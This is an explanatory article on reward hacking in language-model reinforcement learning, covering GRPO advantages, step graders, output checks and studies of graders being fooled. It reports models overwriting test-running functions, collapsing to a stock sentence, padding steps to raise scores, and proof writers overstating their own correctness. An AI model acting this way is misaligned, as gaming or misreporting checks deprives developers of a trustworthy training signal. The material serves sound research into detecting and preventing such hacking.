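# Step-by-step graders and plausibility checks against reward hacking in language-model training

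## How a reward goes wrong and where a check can be added

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task better. In language models it happens during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model answers prompts, receives a number (the reward) for each answer, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want. For example, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model to write programs that had to pass a set of tests, and the model learned to overwrite the function that ran the tests.

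Some hacks are hard to spot, but others produce output that anyone would see is wrong. One model trained on the scores of a step-by-step grader learned to write a single stock sentence, and another gave the same answer to every question. One defence is to grade the steps of the work as well as its result. Another is to add a second check on whether the outputs are plausible, relevant and varied. Either defence must act through the same training loop that produced the hack, so the arithmetic of that loop determines much of what the defence can do.

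### From a prompt to an update

Training starts from a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several complete responses, called rollouts. Rollouts for the same prompt differ because the policy draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes. A grader gives each rollout a reward, and the training program uses the rewards to adjust the policy's internal numbers, then moves on to new prompts. In the programming runs of Wong and colleagues, each of the 400 updates used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so the policy wrote about 100,000 responses per run.

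A reward of 0.6 means little by itself. It may be poor for an easy prompt and excellent for a hard one, so the trainer needs something to compare it with. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that has since become common, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which takes the comparison from the other rollouts for the same prompt. A rollout's reward minus the group's average is its advantage:

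advantage of rollout i = reward of rollout i − average reward of the group

*COPO* (2025) describes the method as making a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four responses, A to D, earn rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.0. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.5. The update pushes the policy strongly towards A and away from D, but only slightly towards B and away from C.

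The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. In the example the spread is about 0.36, so A's advantage would become +1.39. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that this division can make updates unstable on very easy and very hard prompts, because the rewards in such a group may barely differ and the divisor is then tiny. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduces a variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), that omits the division, so its advantages in the example would range from +0.5 to −0.5.

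Only differences in reward within a group affect training. If all the rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation for prompts that are too easy or too hard and for policies whose outputs have become alike. *FIPO* (2026) notes that plain GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token of a response, whatever each part contributed, so when a solution has nine sound steps and an error in the tenth, training discourages all ten.

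The usual general way to limit drift is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight of 0.04, and Wong and colleagues used 0.001. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists DAPO, a later relative of GRPO, without a KL penalty.

### Where the reward comes from

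*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true value of a response, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy reward that the grader computes. Hacking happens when training shifts the policy towards responses with a high proxy reward and a lower true value. The two tend to rise together early in training, but strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the data used to build the grader, where the proxy reward no longer tracks the true value. A grader can therefore do well in tests before the policy is trained and still fail during that training.

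How a reward fails depends on its type. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. When a known answer or a test suite exists, a program can compute this reward, which is then called a verified reward. It is easy to compute and leaves little room for opinion, but it checks very little of the response. Wang and colleagues observe that a policy that guesses the right answer and then invents the reasoning gets the same reward as one that works the answer out. A verified reward also requires an answer key, which most writing and conversation lack.

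For tasks without a key, developers usually train a preference reward model. People choose between pairs of responses, and a model learns to give each whole response a single score that fits their choices. The standard rule, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

probability that people prefer X to Y = σ(score of X − score of Y)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by two points is preferred with a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The rule uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 3 has no absolute meaning.

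The score rewards whatever correlated with approval in the comparisons, not just better content. Wang and colleagues mention an authoritative tone and attractive formatting, both of which are easier for a policy to produce than better content. Developers can reduce human labour by using a judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's output, but the reward then inherits the judge's biases and blind spots.

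### How a step grader gets its labels

A process reward model, or step grader, scores each step of a solution given the problem and the steps before it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) places it between an outcome reward, which arrives once at the end of the response, and a token-level reward, which arrives at every token. A step grader gives a reward only at the end of each step. Models lay out their work in different ways, so the boundaries between steps are not obvious, and Liu and colleagues list several competing ways to draw them.

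*DeepSeekMath* also shows how step scores enter the update. The trainer first rescales all the step scores in a group by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the scaled scores for its own step and every later one. If a solution has three steps with scaled scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.2, tokens in the first step get an advantage of −0.2, those in the second −0.7 and those in the third −1.2. The bad step is penalized most, but the good steps before it are penalized too.

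The grader has to learn its scores from labelled steps, and the most direct source of labels is people. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a procedure in which annotators read the question, a standard solution and the model's solution, and look for the first significant error. This is a step where the reasoning is wrong, or one that has to be revised to reach the right answer. Annotators label the steps before the error as correct and the rest as incorrect. This work requires skilled annotators and is expensive for long mathematical solutions.

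In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the readers with sampling. They judged a step by its potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, they cut the solution off there and had another model, the completer, finish it eight times. A program then compared the eight final answers with the known one. If three of the eight are right, the step's "soft" label is 3/8, and its "hard" label is 1 because at least one continuation succeeded. They trained their grader on hard labels, mainly for convenience, and built a training set of about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to harder competition problems.

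Sampling eight continuations for every step of every solution takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduced it by using a binary search to find the first error. The method samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If any of them succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and if none does, it moves to the first half. A 16-step solution then needs about four rounds of sampling instead of sixteen.

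Sampled labels can mark a faulty step as good, because the completer may correct the mistake and still reach the right answer. More computing does not fix this. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) identifies the problem and proposes a stricter test, which divides the success rate after the step by the success rate from the question alone and accepts the step only if the ratio clears a threshold. Sampling can also mark a sound step as bad, since on a hard problem all eight tries from that step may fail. Liu and colleagues draw the underlying distinction between labels for correctness, which human markers supply, and labels for value, meaning the chance of eventual success. A grader trained on value labels can reward a wrong step that is easy to recover from.

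Sampling also requires a known final answer, so it does not by itself extend step grading to counselling or fiction. Whichever labels it was trained on, a step grader is a learned model and makes errors that a policy can find.

### Four ways to apply an output check

An output check is a test, separate from the main reward, for faults such as implausibility, irrelevance, repetition or lack of variety. It may be a judge or a short program that counts repeated phrases. When it finds a fault, the trainer can subtract a penalty, withhold the reward, drop the rollout, or stop the run. Suppose response A is nonsense and the main grader wrongly gave it its reward of 1.0. The table shows the effects of the first three options, which change the update, and of penalising all four responses.

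| Treatment | Rewards (A, B, C, D) | Average | Advantages (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.5 | +0.5, +0.1, −0.1, −0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.8 on A | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1, +0.3, +0.1, −0.3 |
| Reward withheld from A | 0.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.35, +0.15, −0.25 |
| A dropped | none, 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.33 | none, +0.27, +0.07, −0.33 |
| Penalty of 0.8 on all four | 0.2, −0.2, −0.4, −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5, +0.1, −0.1, −0.5 |

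A penalty of 0.8 turns A's advantage from +0.5 to −0.1, so the policy moves away from the response it would otherwise have moved towards most strongly. A penalty of 0.2 would leave A with an advantage of +0.35, still the best in the group, and A's advantage becomes negative only when the penalty exceeds two thirds. The 0.8 penalty also lowers the group's average reward, which raises every other response's advantage by 0.2. As a result, the policy moves slightly towards C, which it was previously learning to avoid.

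Wong and colleagues compare two forms of penalty. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward once the check's suspicion score passes a set level. In their standard setup, that level was meant to flag 5% of innocent responses, and the penalty equalled the full reward for a correct answer. A progressive penalty grows with the suspicion score, so even a small drop in the score raises the policy's reward.

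Withholding the whole reward when a check fails removes the need to choose a penalty size, since no main reward, however high, can outweigh the failure. For the same reason, a good answer that is wrongly flagged loses its entire reward. The reward for the steps can also depend on the result. Posterior-GRPO, a method Liu and colleagues describe for training models to write code, adds a reward for the quality of the reasoning only when the finished program is correct.

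A gentler option is to drop the rollout, which Wong and colleagues call screening. A flagged rollout is left out of the group's average and the reward-driven part of the update, but the KL penalty still applies to it. Screening therefore neither reinforces the fault nor discourages it. Heavy screening leaves some groups with few rollouts to compare and in effect shrinks the batch.

Stopping the run means going back to an earlier saved version of the policy, repairing the reward and starting again. It is hard to know when to stop. In some experiments in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), the researchers ended training whenever the reward began to fall. This is a sensible guard against instability, but it is nearly useless against reward hacking, because hacking makes the reward go up. Detecting hacking requires a person or a model to read the outputs. *Reproducing,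 Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a language model that reads three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced points in a run. It dates the start of the hacking to the earliest suspicious point that later points support. The test used controlled runs, but a developer could use similar readings to halt a run in progress.

### When every rollout has the same fault

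In the last row of the table, all four responses receive a penalty of 0.8, which lowers every reward and the average by 0.8. The advantages are therefore the same as with no check, and the policy still moves towards A. Dividing by the standard deviation would not help, because the spread of the rewards is also unchanged. A uniform penalty, however large, cannot train away a fault that every rollout for a prompt shares.

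If a penalty p falls on k rollouts in a group of G, the advantage of each flagged rollout drops by p × (1 − k/G) and that of each clean one rises by p × k/G. With 15 of 16 rollouts flagged and a penalty of 0.8, the single clean rollout gains 0.75 and the others lose 0.05 each. One clean rollout is therefore enough for the penalty to affect the update, but if every rollout is flagged, the penalty leaves all the advantages unchanged.

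The other treatments have the same problem. Withholding the reward from the whole group makes every reward zero, and dropping the whole group leaves nothing to compare. Both stop the policy from learning the hack further on that prompt, but neither trains it away from the hack. A progressive penalty can still help if some responses show the fault more strongly than others. Prompts on which a few rollouts remain clean can also help, if what the policy learns from them carries over. It is therefore better to catch a fault early, while the policy still produces alternatives.

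The number of responses a check covers also affects what it can detect. A check on one response can detect garbled text, an answer to a different question, or a sentence repeated ten times. Detecting that the same good sentence appears in all 256 responses of a batch requires comparing responses with one another. To detect collapse, in which the policy gives nearly the same output whatever the prompt, the check has to compare responses to different prompts. Sixteen rollouts for one arithmetic problem ought to agree on the answer, but the same answer to sixteen different problems is a sign of collapse.

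A batch check that measures variety gives one number for the whole batch, and if the trainer subtracts that number from every reward, it cancels out like the uniform penalty above. To use the check in the reward, the trainer has to divide the penalty among individual rollouts, for instance by how closely each resembles the rest. This works while the rollouts still differ, but once they are nearly identical, their penalties are too. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) warns that when groups are uniform, advantages vanish and learning stagnates. At that stage, a batch check is probably more useful as an alarm that stops the run than as another term in the reward.

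## Marking the steps of mathematical solutions

With a verified reward, which checks only the final answer, a lucky guess scores as high as a real solution. Step grading should change this, because a grader that reads the working can lower the reward for a wrong step even when the final answer is right. Mathematics suits this approach because models write their steps down and experts mostly agree on which ones are valid.

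### Right answers from wrong working

DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They measured the final-answer error, which is the share of test problems with a wrong answer, and the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step. A program can measure the final-answer error, but people have to read the working to find the trace error, so annotators checked 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

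For the outcome version, the researchers showed the model five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, trained the model on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. For the process version, they trained the model to imitate the worked solutions that people had written for the dataset. At test time each model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or one of two graders chose among them. The researchers trained the outcome grader to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and the step grader on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

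| Training | How one of 96 solutions was chosen | Wrong final answers | Faulty working among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then training against the outcome grader | Outcome grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
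| Human solutions, then training against the step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, the two versions got nearly the same number of problems wrong, but 19.8% of the outcome version's right answers came from faulty working, compared with 11.4% of the process version's. These estimates are rough. The outcome version's rate ranges from 7.9% if both annotators had to object to 31.7% if only one did, and the process version's ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%.

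One of the faulty solutions concerned a character who changes face masks twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that the character "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled six to get twelve masks for two days. Because twelve is correct, a reward for the final answer cannot discourage the nonsensical sentence.

The study is weaker evidence for step graders specifically. The outcome grader, trained without step labels, reduced faulty working almost as much as the step grader did, and after further training it did slightly better. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside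 mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, but an assistant may get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

### Choosing among many solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using models built on GPT-4 and a harder set of problems, the competition problems in MATH. People labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. The training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly 80 times as many labels as DeepMind had.

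The researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that the current step grader rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The grader must have been wrong about at least one step in each, whereas labeling obviously bad solutions does little to improve it. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this kind of selection made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

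To test the graders, a fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Each grader picked one solution per problem, and a program checked that solution's final answer. The step grader's picks were right on 78.2% of the problems. It beat the outcome grader at every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew with that number. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates for each, the step grader picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome grader and 61.3% for a majority vote.

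The large graders were trained on different solutions, so their results do not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step grader, in place of human annotators, labelled the same solutions for several small graders. Small graders trained on step labels did better than those trained on whole-solution labels at every dataset size. Among those trained on whole-solution labels, small graders did better when the large grader judged whether the solution was sound than when a program checked whether the answer was right. According to the researchers, checking answers marks solutions as correct even when they reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and such solutions therefore mislead graders as well as policies.

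This is the best result for step grading, but it has two limits. The test counted right answers, so it does not show how many of the chosen solutions had sound working. The researchers also deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so it had no chance to learn which solutions the grader scored highly.

### Why training is harder on a grader than choosing is

Suppose one response in 10,000 contains odd phrasing that makes the grader give it full marks by mistake. If the grader picks the best of 100 responses, such a response is among them for at most 1% of problems. In general, picking the best of n responses cannot make any response more than n times as likely.

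Training has no such limit. The odd response earns a high reward, so the update makes it a little more likely, and the policy then produces it and is rewarded for it more often. If its probability grew by 10% per update, it would make up half of all responses after about 90 updates, well within the 400 updates of Wong and colleagues' runs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the difference with KL divergence, the distance from the starting model that a KL penalty limits. For the best of n responses there is an exact formula:

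KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is about 3.6 with 100 candidates, about 6.5 with 1,860, and still only 10 with 60,000. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

To see what this does to quality, Gao and colleagues let a large preference reward model stand in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised responses against the small models and tracked the large model's score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fitted the true score:

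choosing the best of n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on factors such as the size of the small reward model. In both formulas, α captures the early gain and β the later loss. The true score under best-of-n therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, so choosing among too many candidates also lowers the true score from its peak.

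Distance alone does not explain the overshoot, because for a given KL divergence, choosing the best of several candidates both gains and overshoots faster than reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at the same small-model score, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true quality. Choosing is gentler mainly because it can score no higher than the best candidate the starting model writes, while training can keep raising the score. In their runs, a KL penalty helped no more than stopping earlier would have, although they caution that this may depend on the settings.

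More data for the grader helps, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best achievable performance grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model or the KL divergence allowed. By that rule, making use of twice the divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons.

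Both studies used reward models that score whole responses. Step graders seem at least as vulnerable to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues conclude from the published comparisons that step graders are often better than outcome graders at choosing solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and they may be open to severe hacking. The high score in Lightman's test is therefore only weak evidence of how well that grader would work as a training reward.

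### A grader for proofs, and a check on its criticisms

Developers cannot grade proofs with an answer key, because many problems state the result and ask only for the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and then trained another to write proofs that would pass.

The researchers began with 17,503 problems from an online archive of mathematics contests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, and experts scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or gap got 0.

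Next they trained the grader, which they call the verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, without a model solution, then lists the faults it finds and gives a score. Its own reward during this training was:

verifier's reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. This reward can be exploited because it depends on the score and ignores the list of faults. When a proof is bad, the verifier can invent an error, give a score of 0, and still receive the full reward, so the faulty-working problem can also occur in the verifier.

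The remedy was a second check, which the researchers call meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's analyses on whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. A further model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings, and its rating became another factor in the reward:

verifier's reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × rating of the analysis

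Suppose a proof deserves 0. One analysis gives it 0 because of an invented error, and another finds the real error but leniently gives 0.5. Under the original reward, the analyses earn 1 and 0.5, so training favours the one with the invented error. If the meta-verifier rates the first analysis 0 and the second 1, they earn 0 and 0.5, and training favours the one that found the real error. In effect, the meta-verifier checks the grader's output and withholds the reward when the check fails.

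The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The rise is encouraging, but the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the final ratings, so a verifier that had learned to get high ratings without writing better analyses would show the same improvement.

With the verifier in place, Shao and colleagues trained the proof writer using GRPO. The writer had a bad habit. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well:

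writer's reward = format × (0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × reward for the self-assessment)

The closer the self-assessment's score is to the verifier's, the higher its reward. The second check scales this reward down if the faults listed in the self-assessment are not real. The table gives the total reward when the format is correct and the self-assessment fully passes the second check.

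| Proof | Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal error, verifier finds it | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error, verifier finds it | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Fatal error, verifier misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal error, verifier misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A writer that admits an error gets a higher reward than one that hides it, as long as the verifier finds the error. If the verifier misses the error, a writer that admits it loses 0.24. The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right.

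The loop then starts again. A better writer produces proofs whose errors are harder to find, and the verifier trains on these proofs. At first, experts labelled them with the help of several verifier analyses per proof. In the last two rounds, labelling was fully automatic. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survived the vote, the proof got that score. If no reported fault survived, the proof got a 1. Unclear cases were dropped. Spot checks found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Still, if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof goes back into the training data labelled as correct.

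The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs, so the scores depend on a large search but not on the verifier. The search started with 64 proofs per problem and refined them for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed 64 separate checks. The contest results therefore support the system as a whole but provide little evidence of how much the second check contributed.

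The verifier examines the steps but gives one score per proof, so training still treats sound and faulty steps in the same proof alike, as it does with an outcome reward. This method improves on an outcome reward because the score depends on the working.

### Steps that only look sound

Several groups have since trained models on graded proofs. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way. For each of about 5,000 problems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme, with credit for intermediate results and deductions for known mistakes. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, used the scheme to grade proofs during training. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model often wrote circular arguments and unjustified simplifications, which the team's human evaluator attributed to earlier training for final answers.

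The model first learned to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs and then trained on the graded reward. Its ProofBench score rose from 19.5% to 44.9%, with 11.6 points of the gain coming from the second stage. Nearly all of its improvement on IMO-ProofBench, from 20.4% to 40.0%, came from imitation.

Qu and colleagues also looked for reward hacking. The evaluator read a sample of proofs and found no clear sign of it, but had one large disagreement with Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the benchmarks. Gemini had given a generous grade to a long calculation for an IMO problem that the evaluator judged wrong, citing an algebraic error and too many gaps. The team does not regard this as deliberate hacking, since other models try similar approaches. But even without intent, a policy will learn to write more calculations with gaps if the judge passes them.

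NVIDIA's effort was much larger. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained a version of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra with DeepSeek's proof reward, without the self-assessment term. A search combining this version with two others scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The system's own graders and a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had both estimated about 32. The whole discrepancy came from two problems on which both panels gave more credit than the official graders, who awarded each proof one point. The researchers call this a "shared blind spot".

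They also audited their graders on 300 proofs, using the jury's verdict as the truth. The standard Nemotron accepted 31.6% of the proofs the jury rejected, even though all eight of its judgements had to agree. A panel of the two specially trained versions, with sixteen judgements that all had to agree, accepted only 1.1% of them, but it also rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs. This is acceptable in a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool and can be refined. In training, the same rule would discourage most of the good proofs.

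Requiring unanimous grades did not catch every error either. One accepted proof rested on a false symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its result, yet each of the three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks all eight times. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks, on the reasoning that only a few attempts may catch a subtle flaw. This works when the checks make different mistakes, but repeated judgements from one model often make the same one. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites documented cases in which repeated refinement led to a wrong proof that both the solver and the grader considered essentially correct.

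Step grading can remove the reward for a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, but only if the grader recognises the error. A flawed proof that the grader accepts as sound still earns full marks.

This matters most on hard problems. Suppose all 16 rollouts for a problem are flawed and the grader catches 15 of them. The one it misses gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.94, and the others get −0.06 each. With a perfect grader, all 16 would get zero and the policy would learn nothing. On problems beyond the policy's ability, the entire training signal therefore comes from the grader's mistakes. Developers can leave such problems out, as Moshkov and colleagues did by keeping only problems that the starting model solved in one to three of four attempts. But another model judged those attempts, so a problem the starting model never solved could still get through if some of its wrong solutions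 were convincing.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad, such as imprecise notation or a lemma applied without justification. These errors are a fair test of the weakness at issue because each one is in an otherwise good proof. Twenty models graded the 48 resulting solutions out of 7. Two human experts gave scores within one point of each other 85% of the time. On a standard measure of agreement that penalises large differences most, the experts scored 0.76 with each other, and no model agreed that closely with the human grades.

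Formal proof can avoid this problem. Lean is a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every inference. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's feedback on each step as a reward during training, so a step that merely looks valid fails the check. However, the policy has to write in Lean, and someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. A model still grades proofs written in ordinary English, and the policy may learn to fool it.

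## Training on step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with a step grader's score as its only reward. The prompts came from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math contest with whole-number answers. The researchers tracked how often the model's final answers were right but did not use this in the reward.

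The experiment used two public graders. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates, at each step, the chance that the solution will succeed, and the reward was its estimate after the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was its lowest step score.

| Grader | Reward during training | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning |
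| Qwen | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates | Fell to 0% | One stock sentence |

The contest has 30 problems a year, so 3–4% is about one problem. With the Qwen grader, the policy collapsed and for every problem wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

### Why an empty answer gets full marks

The stock sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no mathematical error. The Qwen grader works much like an examiner who only deducts marks for errors and so would give a blank page full marks. A more accurate grader of this type would not help, because even a perfect detector of wrong steps would find nothing wrong with the sentence.

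The way people label steps probably adds to the problem. *AutoPRM* describes a procedure that counts every step before the first error as correct. Solutions often open with a remark like this one, so a grader trained on such labels will learn to score these remarks as correct.

Taking the lowest score also favours short answers, because each further step can lower the reward but never raise it. Suppose the grader wrongly faults one sound step in 20, independently of the others. The chance that a correct solution has no step faulted is then 95% for one step, 60% for 10 steps and 36% for 20 steps.

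Once a few rollouts stop after the opening remark, GRPO quickly makes such rollouts more common. If seven of eight rollouts attempt the problem and score 0.2, while the eighth stops early and scores 1.0, the average is 0.3. The rollout that stops early gets an advantage of +0.7, and each real attempt gets −0.1. Once all eight rollouts contain only the opening remark, they score the same, so every advantage is zero and the reward no longer changes the policy.

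The Skywork grader has a different weakness, which is that it mistakenly gave high scores to wrong solutions. A promise to solve the problem does not make success more likely, so the stock sentence should get little credit from a grader that estimates the chance of success. After the last step, the answer is already right or wrong, so a perfect grader of this type would give 1 or 0, just like a verified reward. A better grader would make fewer mistakes of this kind.

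### Rewording the high-scoring solutions

Tiwari and colleagues then tested whether the Skywork scores had risen because of better reasoning or because of phrasing. They took the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. If the scores reflected only the reasoning, they should have stayed the same.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
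|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

gain from training = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

loss from rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share of the gain due to style = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

The other 57% of the gain survived rewording, and the researchers call it the content component. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so the policy may have learned to include kinds of step that the grader scores highly rather than to do better mathematics. Rewording would leave those steps in place. The 43% figure is also uncertain because the comparison does not include reworded solutions from the starting model, which would show how much rewording alone lowers the score.

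In a separate test, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the average score by only 0.01 to 0.02. That test used a larger version of the Skywork grader, so the results are only loosely comparable. Still, the comparison suggests that a grader can reward style heavily once a policy has trained against it, even if rewording ordinary solutions barely changes its scores.

### Errors that the graders overlook

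The separate test covered the Qwen grader and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader. The researchers edited either the solution or the question and measured the average change in score. A good grader's scores would stay the same after rewording but change sharply after an edit that introduced a mismatch or a false assumption.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
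| Numbers in the question changed, solution left as it was | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted into the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

One inserted assumption was that two numbers in a remainder problem were greater than 20. The Qwen grader penalised most inserted assumptions heavily but let many others through. The Skywork grader reacted weakly on average.

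The results for solutions paired with unrelated questions are unclear because the paper's text and averages conflict. According to the text, Skywork reliably lowers its score, typically by about 0.8, while Qwen mostly does not. But the averages show a larger drop for Qwen than for Skywork. They also show that removing the question barely changed Qwen's scores, so its grade seems to depend little on whether the solution answers a question.

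*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edits that leave the final answer unchanged can raise a solution's score. It tried three kinds of edit on 4,687 solutions with five step graders. Adding steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones raised the Qwen grader's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. Reordering the steps raised the Math-Shepherd grader's score by the same margin in 32.8% of cases. Adding words such as "clearly" had less effect.

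These edits leave the correct answer unchanged, so a higher score does limited harm. But in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (August 2026), Shihab and Afrin tested whether wrong answers could also gain higher scores. They took correct solutions to school word problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and searched for further edits that would raise the score above its original value. When they averaged the Qwen grader's step scores, they found 44 such cases, affecting about 17% of the 107 problems, with a largest rise of 0.294.

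Padding caused the rises. In a control experiment, edits that only damaged the solution never raised the score, while edits that also added harmless steps did. For a solution with k steps and m added ones, the arithmetic is:

change in average = m/(k + m) × (average score of added steps − average score of original steps)

If five steps average 0.70 and the edit adds five that average 0.95, the solution's average score rises by 0.125, even though its answer is now wrong. Using the lowest step score instead of the average left only one such case, but Tiwari's policy collapsed under that same rule.

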